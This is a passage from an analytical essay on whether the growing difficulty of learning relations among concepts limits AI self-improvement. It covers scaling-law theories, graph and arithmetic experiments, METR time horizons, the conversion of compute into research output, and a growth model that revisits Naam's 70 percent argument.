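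Another explanation starts from the model's width, which is how many numbers it uses to represent each token. Superposition lets a model represent more features than this, but overlapping features interfere, so when one is active, the others appear slightly active too.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used a small artificial model to study how much this adds to the loss. When the model represented only the most common features, its loss depended on how frequent the features were, much as in the quanta theory. When it represented all of them, the loss was inversely proportional to its width (its number of dimensions) for a wide range of frequencies. This is because the average squared overlap between two random directions is one divided by the number of dimensions, so it is 0.001 in a thousand dimensions and 0.0005 in two thousand. Four families of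 openly available language models showed the same pattern.

A transformer has roughly 12 × width² × depth parameters, where depth is the number of layers. If width and depth grow in proportion, a model with eight times as many parameters is twice as wide, which halves the interference. Loss then falls as N^(−1/3), where N is the number of parameters, and the exponent of 1/3 is close to the measured 0.34.

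Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* combines this result with two others. Error falls in inverse proportion to depth, because the layers mostly do similar work and their errors average out. It also falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time, because the adjustments to a model shrink as it becomes confident about the next token. A fit to about 200 of the Chinchilla results gave exponents of 0.98 for width, 1.2 for depth and 0.30 for data, where the theory predicts 1, 1 and 1/3. The theory's exponent for compute is 1/6, so halving the reducible loss takes 64 times as much compute. That multiple is between the figures from the two Chinchilla fits.

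Liu distinguishes representing concepts from learning how they interact, and attributes the learning of interactions to the layers. In this account, the loss from learning interactions falls as 1/depth because the layers are redundant, and the explanation doesn't involve the number of possible combinations. Liu argues that if layers could instead build on one another, loss might fall exponentially with depth.

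With that change and a faster way of learning which words are likely, Liu's most optimistic estimate of the compute exponent is 1/2. Halving the reducible loss would then take four times the compute instead of 64 times. Nobody has built such a model. But if Liu is right about the causes, the present exponents come from a type of network that AI research could replace. A slowdown caused by the number of relations in the world would be much harder to remove.

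### Patterns in the data

Superposition explains the scaling curve mainly through the network, whereas a rival family of theories explains it through the data. One version starts from a table of how strongly each feature of the data varies with every other. The table can be split into independent patterns, and the list of their strengths, in order, is called its spectrum. In a low-rank table the strengths would soon drop to almost nothing, but in natural data they tend to decline slowly across a great many patterns.

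Suppose the strength of the nth pattern is 1/n² and the learner learns the strongest patterns first. After it has learned 100 patterns, the remaining strengths add up to about 1/100, and after 200, to about 1/200. The loss again follows a power law, by the same arithmetic as for quanta. Barkeshli and colleagues note that many theorists have proved results of this kind for linear models and related methods, but that language models differ greatly from the models in those proofs.

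In this version, relations are what the model learns, since the table records how pairs of features vary together. But learning slows because the remaining patterns get weaker. The theory also implies that choosing better data can make a large difference. If the patterns needed for some branch of mathematics rank around 100,000th in ordinary web text and 10,000th in a carefully selected collection, a model learning from the selected collection has to learn only a tenth as many patterns to reach them.

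*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives scaling laws from the statistics of words instead. It starts from Zipf's law, by which a word's frequency falls as a power of its rank, and shows how the growth of vocabulary and information with text length can lead to a power law for loss. The paper does not explain why language has these statistics.

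Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, used this kind of theory to make a numerical prediction. In a collection of text, they measured how fast the correlation between two tokens weakens as the distance between them grows, and how much easier the next token becomes to predict given more of the preceding text.

Random variation in a sample hides weak correlations, and it shrinks with the square root of the amount of text. If the correlation between tokens halved whenever the distance between them doubled, detecting it at twice the distance would take four times as much text. In TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT models, doubling the usable distance removes about 20 percent of the reducible loss, so quadrupling the data would do the same. The halving is only an example, but the same calculation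 with the measured rate gives a data exponent without fitting anything to the loss curve. The predictions closely matched the results of training transformers on TinyStories and Wikipedia articles.

The assumption in this derivation that matters most for the sceptic's third premise is that once a model has enough data to use tokens at some distance, it quickly learns how to combine them. A learner that treated every sequence of tokens separately could not do this, because a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs and about 127 trillion sequences of three. Cagnetta and colleagues expect simple word-counting models and shallow networks to have this difficulty. The transformers' results matched the prediction, so they apparently avoided it, at least for the average token and at the small scale of these experiments.

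This is the best evidence from scaling laws against the view that learning relations is combinatorially hard in general. It does not cover relations like parity, which produce no correlation between pairs of tokens. Such relations could be too rare in stories and encyclopedia articles to affect the average.

### Training on nothing but relations

Barkeshli and colleagues came closest to measuring a scaling law for relation learning itself. They made graphs (networks of nodes joined by links), generated sequences by following random links from node to node, and trained transformers to predict the next node. The nodes have no meaning, so the transformers can learn only which nodes are linked and how likely each step is. If nodes stand for concepts, the links are relations of order two.

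Most of the transformers had two layers and read 50 nodes at a time. Their widths ranged from 128 to 4,096, or roughly 400,000 to 400 million parameters, excluding those that represent individual nodes. In the random graphs, every pair of nodes was equally likely to be linked. In the hub graph, a few nodes had very many links, as a few words do in human word associations. The largest graph recorded which tokens follow which in a collection of educational web pages.

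Barkeshli and colleagues also trained models on text generated by small transformers, which is more complex than a random walk but simpler than real language. The last column is approximate because it is calculated from their average exponents with the compute rule above.

| Training data | Parameter exponent | Data exponent | Compute to halve reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random graph, 1,000 nodes, 5,000 links | 0.67 | 0.68 | 8 times |
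| Random graph, 8,192 nodes, 53,292 links | 1.03 | 0.75 | 5 times |
| Hub graph, 8,192 nodes, 49,131 links | 0.82 | 0.74 | 6 times |
| Random graph, 50,000 nodes, 2 million links | 2.44 | 1.36 | 2 times |
| Token pairs from real text, 50,000 nodes, 33 million links | 0.98 | 0.55 | 7 times |
| Text generated by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 | 16 times |
| Text generated by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 | 18 times |
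| Real text | 0.50 | 0.41 | 22 times |

The loss followed a power law even on the random graphs, which have no power laws in their links or their spectrum. For the graph with 8,192 nodes, a power law fitted the effect of more data with about 1/24 of the mean squared error of an exponential curve. Every link in the random graphs is about equally common, so by the quanta theory a network should instead learn all the links at about the same time. A scaling law therefore doesn't require a power law in the data, though one may be enough to produce it.

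The random graphs with more nodes did not have lower exponents either, although they would have if each additional concept made the rest harder to learn. This comparison is weak, because the random graph with 50,000 nodes also had many more links per node than the smaller ones, and a power law fitted its results less well. The graph of token pairs does have a lower data exponent, 0.55, but some of its links are also far more common than others. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that the results on random graphs depended on carefully chosen training settings, and that the exponents changed with the range of results used to fit them.

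A simpler calculation in the same paper shows more directly that the number of tokens needed to learn pairs grows with the number of links rather than the number of possible pairs, because unlinked pairs never appear in the learner's data. For a learner that just counts how often each step occurs, the reducible loss is about (2 × links − nodes) / (2 × tokens) once it has plenty of data. Reaching a reducible loss of 0.01 takes about 450,000 tokens for the graph with 1,000 nodes and 4.9 million for the one with 8,192. Between the two graphs, the tokens needed and the number of links both grow about 11-fold, while the number of possible pairs grows 67-fold.

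The bottom half of the table gives the sceptic some support. Going from token pairs to real text triples the compute needed for each halving, so structure beyond pairs does seem to slow learning down. But most of the change is in the parameter exponent, which roughly halves. The third premise predicts a need for more and more examples, which should show up in the data exponent, but that exponent falls only from 0.55 to 0.41. The figure of 22 for real text comes from small networks with a short context, so it isn't comparable with the 49 to 90 for the Chinchilla models.

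### Why loss says little about capabilities

A transformer trained to predict random walks on a random graph follows a scaling law, though it can do nothing else. In some simpler, solvable models of scaling, the loss falls as a power law even though the features are random and fixed. Power laws are therefore compatible with learning useful concepts, but they don't explain why language models can write programs or prove theorems. Some structure in the data beyond its correlations must explain those abilities.

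Loss also averages over skills that differ greatly in importance. Liu points out that a wide model and a deep one can have the same loss while the first is better at recalling facts and the second at reasoning. Michaud and colleagues found that the models they studied predicted a large share of tokens almost perfectly, so the average loss came mostly from tokens with a loss of 5 to 10 bits each. Many such tokens, like a stranger's name in a blog post, may have nothing to do with understanding.

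Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a difficult relation that matters for AI research, and a model that hasn't learned the relation has a loss 5 bits higher on that token. Learning all such relations would lower the average loss by 0.0005 bits, or about 0.2% of Chinchilla's reducible loss, which is about 0.23 bits by the refitted formula. A scaling curve could therefore look smooth whether models had hit a severe bottleneck in learning these relations or made a breakthrough, so the smooth power law neither proves nor rules out a combinatorial limit.

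### Measurements that could separate the explanations

Some of the theories predict different results when the data change and the network stays the same. In the experiment with 500 parity problems, the frequency of the nth problem fell as n^−1.4, so the quanta theory predicts a parameter exponent of 0.4. It would predict 0.8 if the frequencies fell as n^−1.8. Under strong superposition, the loss should stay inversely proportional to width even if the frequencies of features change. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the data exponent to vary between collections of text, whereas Liu expects it to stay near 1/3 as long as the next token is fairly predictable.

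None of these tests would isolate the difficulty of learning relations. To do that, an experimenter would have to vary how many concepts each relation connects while keeping the relations equally common. Otherwise, relations among three concepts will look harder than relations between two simply because they come up less often. Yao and colleagues used invented people, which would suit this experiment well, and measured how many questions a network needed to pass a test. The next step would be to measure how the loss on questions with one, two and three hops falls as compute grows, then repeat this with twice as many people and relations.

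Suppose halving the loss takes 50 times the compute for one-hop questions. If it also takes about 50 times for two and three hops, and still does when the number of concepts doubles, then learning longer chains takes more compute only by a constant factor. If it instead takes 50, 200 and 1,000 times the compute for one, two and three hops, and the gaps widen as concepts are added, then the slowdown comes from combining concepts, as the sceptic claims. Running the experiment with and without written intermediate steps would also show whether writing them avoids the slowdown.

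## Converting compute into capability

The fourth premise is about capability, and a falling loss doesn't settle it, because whether returns diminish depends on how one measures capability. Suppose a model answers 60 percent of exam questions correctly, and two successive tenfold increases in compute raise its score to 80 and then 90 percent. The gains in score shrink from 20 points to 10. But the share of wrong answers halves each time, which looks like steady progress, and the average number of questions per mistake rises from 2.5 to 5 and then to 10, so by that measure the gains grow.

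Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no scale on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, as each extra degree Celsius means the same rise in temperature. Benchmark scores can usually show which of two models is better, but not how much better. Two people can therefore agree about every measurement and still disagree about whether returns diminish. That question can be answered only for a particular output, which for an intelligence explosion is AI research.

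### Exponential compute, linear gains

Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing resources behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which he expects many readers to find implausible. If intelligence grows more slowly than its inputs, exponential growth in intelligence requires inputs that grow faster than exponentially.

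His main evidence comes from *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), which compares computing power with performance in five fields.

| Field | Measure | Gain from ten times the computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points |
| Weather | Accuracy of three-day forecasts | A third of a degree |
| Protein folding | Match to the real molecule, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points |
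| Oil exploration at BP | Share of wells that succeed | 43 percentage points |

In every field, performance improved roughly linearly as computing power grew exponentially. Computing power accounted for 49 to 94 percent of the variation in performance. These figures are correlations, and algorithms also improved over the same decades. Thompson and colleagues mention a finding that a modern chess program could have played at Garry Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 computer, whereas IBM's Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to beat him a few years later.

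The linear pattern also depends heavily on the choice of measures. The Elo system rates players on a logarithmic scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, counting a draw as half a win. A gain of 242 points therefore multiplies a program's odds against a fixed opponent by 10^(242/400), or about four. If ten times the computing power always quadruples the odds, the odds grow in proportion to computing power raised to the exponent 0.6. Returns still diminish, but exponential growth in computing power brings exponential growth in the odds of winning.

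The protein score and the share of successful wells can't exceed 100, so neither could grow exponentially for long. But the oil figures are still a warning, because at a fixed level of computing power, BP's success rate fell by 14 percentage points a year as the easier wells ran out. The figures in the table imply that BP had to double its computing power every year to keep its success rate from falling.

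Thorstad anticipates the objection that these measures capture intelligence poorly, and asks his opponents for a better measure that has grown exponentially. In 2024, he thought nobody had offered a plausible one. The time horizons published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, have since become the obvious candidate.

### Charts with logarithmic axes

The philosopher Toby Ord raised the same worry about language models in two essays from 2025. OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 with a chart of its accuracy on AIME, an exam for strong high-school mathematicians. Accuracy rose in a straight line against compute plotted on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute by a fixed factor. Ord points out that computer scientists usually take such a pattern as a sign of brute force, such as trying every possible solution one by one. This is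 close to the sceptic's picture of a learner working through combinations.

He also notes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before, and that anyone who spends 70 times as much on something expects to notice a difference. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for each level of performance, but he thinks they don't change the shape of the curve. One of his figures overstates the problem. He reads OpenAI's 2020 charts as showing that halving the loss takes a million times the compute, but the fits in those charts didn't include a floor below which the loss can't fall. Halving the part of the loss above the floor takes 49 to 90 times the compute.

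In his second essay, Ord distinguishes two ways of improving a reasoning model. One is to give it more compute to think with when it answers (inference compute), and the other is to give it more reinforcement learning during training. On several tests, raising accuracy from 20 to 80 percent took about 100 times the inference compute. He estimates that the same gain would take about 10,000 times the reinforcement learning.

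Accuracy on a fixed exam has a ceiling, so odds are again more informative. Going from 20 to 80 percent accuracy raises the odds of a correct answer sixteenfold, from 1 to 4 up to 4 to 1. The odds therefore grew roughly as inference compute to the power 0.6, about the same exponent as in chess, and as reinforcement learning compute to the power 0.3.

Ord's argument about how much compute training requires doesn't depend on the scale. Early reasoning models used very little reinforcement learning. If it starts at 1 percent of the compute used for a model's initial training, increasing it tenfold raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the initial amount, or by 9 percent. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as initial training, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times that amount, making it 5.5 times as large. Companies could therefore make large gains with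 little extra compute, but only once. Ord thought in October 2025 that these gains were nearly over. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post about METR's figures, similarly predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning would take up a sizeable share of compute.

He doesn't conclude that scaling is a waste of money. A model that could do half of the world's work would justify enormous costs.

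### IQ points for ten times the compute

The LessWrong post mentioned earlier, which ties intelligence to the logarithm of compute and data, estimates the returns to compute in IQ points. According to the post, AI typically goes from solving less than 10 percent of a benchmark to more than 90 percent in about a year, during which effective compute grows about tenfold. A person's chance of answering a typical IQ test question correctly rises from 10 to 90 percent over a range of about 50 IQ points. If the two ranges correspond, ten times the effective training compute adds about 50 IQ points. The post gives a plausible range of 25 to 100.

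At 50 points for each tenfold increase, going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 would take 18 tenfold increases, more than known physical limits seem likely to allow. The author therefore considers an intelligence explosion hard to produce, though not impossible. A more direct measurement, from a project that gives IQ tests to language models, gives a lower figure. Scores rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 by mid-2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. The author treats this as a lower bound, because models are much better at some questions than at others, which slows the rise of their overall score.

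In the comments, one reader objected that the curves look alike because of how people design benchmarks. Nobody releases a benchmark that models have already mastered, and designers choose questions hard enough to last for a while, so the curves might look similar no matter how fast AI was improving. Another reader pointed out that small models trained to imitate larger ones don't seem 30 to 100 IQ points less intelligent, as the formula would predict. The author replied that such training uses compute unusually efficiently.

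A third reader asked how much an extra IQ point is worth, which is the most important question for the sceptic's argument. The answer might vary by task, and the post's assumptions suggest that it can be large. In the post's model, ten times the compute adds only 50 IQ points but multiplies the odds of solving a given problem by 81, enough to raise the chance of success from 10 percent (odds of 1 to 9) to 90 percent (9 to 1). The author accepts that a modest difference in IQ can be decisive, and argues that a mind 100 points ahead could reliably beat its rival if it could choose problems that only it can solve.

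### Small gains in accuracy and much longer tasks

Capability can also grow faster than a test score suggests because long tasks consist of many steps. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and any error ruins the task. It finishes n steps with probability p^n, so the length it can finish with probability s is ln(s)/ln(p). With 99 percent accuracy per step, it has even odds of finishing a task of about 69 steps, and with 99.9 percent accuracy, that rises to about 693 steps. The gain of 0.9 percentage points lets the model finish tasks about ten times longer because it cuts the error rate to a tenth.

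Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) start from this calculation in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They point out that the length of task a model can finish could keep doubling while its accuracy per step improved by less and less, so someone who looked only at the accuracy would think progress was stalling. For an even chance of finishing a task of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps, a model needs to get 50, 71, 84, 92 or 96 percent of steps right, respectively.

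Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires almost no knowledge or planning. They gave each model a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters, got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best fell below 50 percent accuracy on the running total within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, with no sign of diminishing gains, though each model family had at most four sizes.

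The errors were not independent. When Sinha and colleagues planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later. Larger models were just as prone to this, but models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering were not affected.

Reasoning also let models carry out many more steps in one go. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage four steps without reasoning, while R1, a reasoning model from the same company, managed over 100. With at least 80 percent accuracy, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add up 120 numbers, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the simple formula held, these models would make one error in about 540, 1,900 and 9,800 steps, respectively. On a test of single steps, they would score 99.8, 99.95 and 99.99 percent and look almost identical.

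For small error rates, task length is inversely proportional to the error rate, so the gain from more compute depends on how fast errors fall as compute grows. The formula alone therefore doesn't show that compounding overcomes diminishing returns to compute. If errors fell only as fast as the reducible loss in the two Chinchilla fits, task length would follow a power law in compute with a very small exponent, and a tenfold increase in task length would take between about 400,000 and 3 million times the compute.

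The experiment also gave the models a dictionary containing all the relations they needed. It therefore shows that models can finish much longer tasks by using the relations they have more reliably, but it can't show how hard new relations are to learn. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks involve choosing among many possible actions and allow models to correct mistakes. If a model with 99 percent accuracy corrected nine out of ten of its errors, it could finish as many steps as one with 99.9 percent accuracy.

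### An index that rises steadily and a horizon that doubles

Progress on real tasks also looks linear on one scale and exponential on another. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, which estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 167. Epoch put the recent trend at about 14 points a year.

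METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed at a given rate, such as 50 or 80 percent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the 50 percent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. More recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months.

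The paper attributes the growth mainly to better reliability. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) likewise notes that models often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the individual steps. This is consistent with small chances of error at each step compounding over a long task.

The index's straight line and the exponential curve of METR's horizon may describe the same progress. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR estimates a horizon by predicting a model's chance of success at a task from the logarithm of the time a person needs to do it. On that scale, doubling a task's length adds the same amount of difficulty whether the task takes a minute or a day. If a model's ability rises by equal steps, its horizon therefore grows by equal multiples. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the index rose by 24 points while METR's horizon went from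 3.5 to 214 minutes, which is nearly six doublings, or about four index points per doubling.

A horizon measured in hours is easier to interpret than an index, but it has become harder to measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon, at about five hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 came out soon afterwards, and its horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than twelve times the bottom, a gap equal to over a year of progress at the recent pace. The test had few very long tasks, and METR often had to guess how long they would take a person.

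In May 2026 METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks and showed some capabilities still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse when a task called for judgment. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

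The gap between tests and ordinary work may be larger still. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam examines data OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the horizon on OpenAI's real internal tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Naam argues that tests favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messy. This is early evidence, since four months allows only one doubling at METR's recent pace, but it concerns the kind of work that matters most for an intelligence explosion.

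The choice of an 80 percent success rate also matters. By the simple formula, a model that gets 99.9 percent of steps right has a 50 percent chance of finishing 693 steps, an 80 percent chance of finishing 223 and a 99 percent chance of finishing 10. A laboratory that can't check a model's work can trust it only with the shorter tasks.

### From a trend over time to an exponent

Neither measure gives the return to compute directly, because both track progress over time, but a rough conversion is possible. Ord cites Epoch AI's estimates that training compute has grown about fourfold a year and that better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year. Effective compute has therefore grown about twelvefold a year. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold a year, so the exponent relating it to effective compute is ln 8/ln 12, or about 0.84.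 Ten times the effective compute would then make the horizon about seven times as long.

| Assumptions | Exponent | Effect of a tenfold increase on the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months, effective compute | 0.48 | 3 times |
| Doubling every 4 months, effective compute | 0.84 | 7 times |
| The same, but one doubling a year comes from more inference compute | 0.56 | 4 times |
| Doubling every 4 months, training compute alone | 1.5 | 32 times |

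The last row counts gains from other improvements as gains from training compute, so a laboratory that used ten times the compute with last year's algorithms shouldn't expect a horizon 32 times as long. The third row is only an illustration, since nobody outside the companies knows how much of the growth came from letting models think for longer. How much did matters for cost, because a company pays for training once but pays for inference every time it uses the model.

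Even the middle rows assume that effective compute caused the whole trend. Laboratories also hired more people, bought better data and aimed their training at the kinds of tasks that METR tests, all of which could make the exponent look higher than it is.

Even with these uncertainties, the horizon grows much faster than the fall in loss alone can explain. If the error rate per step had fallen only as fast as the reducible loss, a twelvefold increase in effective compute would have made the horizon about one and a half times as long, instead of three to eight times. Something else must have reduced the errors that ruin long tasks. Reinforcement learning and better self-correction are likely candidates.

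The return on compute looks different when measured by the index. At the index's growth rate of 14 points a year, a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 13 points, whatever the starting score. A sceptic can call this return logarithmic and an optimist can cite the horizon, but neither has shown that the other is wrong.

Claims that progress is speeding up depend on the scale as well. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on the company's own version of the index. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies'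 models are included. So far, this measure doesn't show the slowdown that Ord's argument about cheap reinforcement learning predicted.

### Research output for each unit of compute

The relevant measure for an intelligence explosion is how much useful AI research a laboratory gets from a given amount of compute. IQ points and hours don't capture this, because a better model may also need more compute to run.

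Suppose, as the LessWrong post's model implies, that training a new model with ten times the compute of the old one multiplies the odds of solving a problem by 81. If the old model solved a problem 1 percent of the time, the new one solves it 45 percent of the time. If the extra compute went into a larger model, by the usual rule it has about three times as many parameters, so each attempt takes about three times as much compute. The laboratory still gets about 15 times as many solutions from the same amount of compute. On a problem that the old model already solved 90 percent of the time, the new one almost always succeeds, but the laboratory gets only about a third as many solutions from the same compute.

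The same improvement can therefore multiply research output or reduce it, depending on the problem. A sensible laboratory would give the easy problems to the old model and the hard ones to the new. Its overall gain would depend on how many valuable problems are just too hard for the old model. If the improvement came from a better algorithm instead of a larger model, each attempt might use no more compute than before, and the gain on the hard problem would then be 45-fold.

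This calculation also assumes that the laboratory can recognise a solution quickly and with little compute. It is easy to check whether a program runs faster, but a proposed research direction may take months and a great deal of compute to test. If people have to examine every proposal, their time becomes the limit. On METR's task of designing evaluations, staff found nothing useful in the models' designs, so running the models more cheaply would only have produced more useless designs.

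The fourth premise could still be true on this scale if each tenfold increase in compute brought fewer valuable research problems within reach than the last, for instance because the next ones depended on combinations of ideas that give no partial clues. But problems can also become easier. As the LessWrong post notes, a problem can go unsolved for decades and then be solved by two or three groups within a month, once other people's results have supplied the missing tools. A research system that solves more problems also makes some of the remaining ones easier, and a curve of one model's scores against its compute doesn't include that effect.

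## Putting the cost of learning into a self-improvement loop

Whether the difficulty of learning limits self-improvement depends on two growth rates. One is how quickly learning gets harder as a system learns more, which is usually the only one sceptics calculate. The other is how much faster the system learns because of what it already knows.

Suppose that mastering n concepts and their k-way relations takes n^k units of work. For pairs, k is 2, so 1,000 concepts take a million units and 2,000 concepts take four million. (There are about n²/2 pairs, but the constant factor changes only the size of the unit.) Suppose also that a system that has mastered n concepts does n^m units of work per day. If m is 0, knowledge doesn't speed up the work. If m is 1, a system with twice as many concepts works twice as fast, and if m is 2, it works four times as fast.

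Going from n concepts to n + 1 takes (n + 1)^k − n^k units of work, which is about k × n^(k−1) when n is large. Dividing the daily work by this cost gives the number of concepts the system learns per day:

growth in n = n^m / (k × n^(k−1)) = n^(m−k+1) / k

The k in the denominator affects only the timescale. The shape of the curve depends on the exponent:

- If m is greater than k, n goes to infinity in a finite time, which mathematicians call finite-time blow-up.
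- If m equals k, n grows exponentially.
- If m is less than k, n grows polynomially, in proportion to time raised to the power 1/(k − m).

The same result follows without the formula. Doubling n multiplies the work of learning by 2^k and the speed by 2^m, so each doubling takes 2^(k−m) times as long as the one before. The table applies this to a system that has to learn pairs, starts with 1,000 concepts and takes a year to reach 2,000.

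| Speed of learning | Second doubling | Third doubling | Time to reach a million concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to concepts known (m = 1) | 2 years | 4 years | 999 years |
| Proportional to pairs known (m = 2) | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| Proportional to triples known (m = 3) | 6 months | 3 months | Just under 2 years |

In the first row, n grows linearly, by 1,000 concepts a year. In the second, n grows exponentially, although the number of relations to learn quadruples each time n doubles. In the third, the doublings get so short that infinitely many would fit into two years.

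If instead every group of concepts, whatever its size, must be learned separately, n concepts require 2^n units of learning. If learning speed is proportional to n, the next concept takes time proportional to 2^n/n. If the eleventh concept takes one day, the twenty-first takes 512 days and the thirty-first takes over 950 years. The number of concepts then grows roughly with the logarithm of time.

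The difference between polynomial and exponential growth matters less in practice than in theory. If k is 2 and m is 1.9, each doubling takes 7 percent longer than the one before, so growth is polynomial and its percentage rate keeps falling. But the system in the table would still reach a million concepts in about fourteen years, compared with ten for exponential growth. Showing that m is slightly less than k therefore rules out an explosion in the strict sense, but not a thousandfold increase within a couple of decades.

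### What the two exponents mean

If we treat the speed of learning as software efficiency, the ratio m/k is r, the return to research, which is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. Doubling cumulative research doubles n^k, which multiplies n by 2^(1/k) and the speed of learning by 2^(m/k), so the speed doubles m/k times. The ratio is greater than one exactly when m is greater than k. Researchers can therefore try to find out whether the loop accelerates by measuring the ratio directly, without counting concepts or relations.

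When the cost is 2^n, r falls as the number of concepts grows. Doubling the cumulative work adds one concept. At ten concepts, that makes the system 10 percent faster, so r is about 0.14. At a hundred concepts, it makes the system 1 percent faster, so r is about 0.014.

In the growth formula, k describes how steeply the work needed for learning rises. This depends on the available clues, so k isn't necessarily the order of the relations. For a six-way relation, k could be anywhere from 6, if only the final result gives a signal, down to 1, if each correct concept gives a new signal. With m equal to 2, each doubling would take 16 times as long as the last if k were 6, but half as long if k were 1. If the system also had to search separately for each relation, and the number of relations grew in proportion to n, k would be higher by one.

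There is less evidence about m. The language model that practised combining string functions then did better at a number game. A general skill made later learning easier, which gives some reason to think m is above zero. Lenat expected Cyc to learn faster as it learned more, but Cyc never learned on its own, so we can't use it to measure m. We can't tell from either example whether m is 0.2 or 3.

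### Naam's 70 percent

The best-known version of the sceptic's calculation comes from two posts that Ramez Naam wrote in 2014 for the blog of the novelist Charlie Stross. In "The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears", which Gwern quotes at length, Naam points out that simulating molecules remains hard even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than in the 1950s. Even the fastest and least accurate methods take work proportional to the square of the problem's size. He argues that if the work of designing a mind grows at the same rate, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design only an AI 70 percent as intelligent as itself.

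This figure follows if a team of level 1 can do just enough work to design a mind of level 1. An AI of level 2 does twice as much work, enough to design a mind of level √2, or 1.41, which is about 70 percent of its own level. But the team in Naam's example has already built a mind of level 2, which takes four units of work by the N² rule. In the same time, the AI would do eight units, enough to design a mind of level √8, or 2.83, which is 41 percent more intelligent than the AI. Gwern adds that an AI can always copy itself, so it would never have to settle for a less intelligent successor.

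Naam's second post, "Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye", has a more careful model that doesn't depend on the 70 percent. One of his readers, Paul Baumbart, made a spreadsheet in which a mind of level 1 can create a mind of level 2. When difficulty rose in proportion to intelligence, intelligence ran away, but it levelled off in every other model in the spreadsheet. Naam concluded that almost any nonlinear rise in difficulty rules out a runaway.

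Whether intelligence levels off under quadratic difficulty also depends on whether each generation can build on earlier work. Suppose designing a mind of level n takes n² units of work, and a mind of level n does 4n units per generation. If the first mind is at level 1 and each generation designs its successor from scratch, the levels approach 4 but never exceed it, because a mind of level 4 does 16 units of work, just enough to design another mind of level 4. If each generation can build on all the work done so far, the levels keep rising.

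| Generation | Starting from scratch | Building on earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.83 | 3.46 |
| 3 | 3.36 | 5.09 |
| 4 | 3.67 | 6.80 |
| 10 | 3.99 | 17.84 |

The last column soon settles into adding about two levels per generation, which is the linear growth the formula gives when k is 2 and m is 1. This column is more realistic because research builds on earlier research. Its growth has no ceiling but doesn't explode, so Naam is right that there is no runaway under these assumptions. But the threshold of linear difficulty applies only because the spreadsheet defines intelligence as the ability to do AI research, which fixes m at 1. With another measure of intelligence, both exponents change, and only their ratio matters.

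Naam's model also leaves out ordinary improvements in hardware. When k is 2 and m is 1, a fixed set of computers adds a fixed number of levels per year, and doubling the computers doubles that number. If computing power doubles every year, so does the yearly gain, and intelligence eventually grows exponentially. For other values, n doubles once for every k − m doublings in computing power. If m is 1, relations of order six with no partial clues would need five doublings in computing power for each doubling of n.

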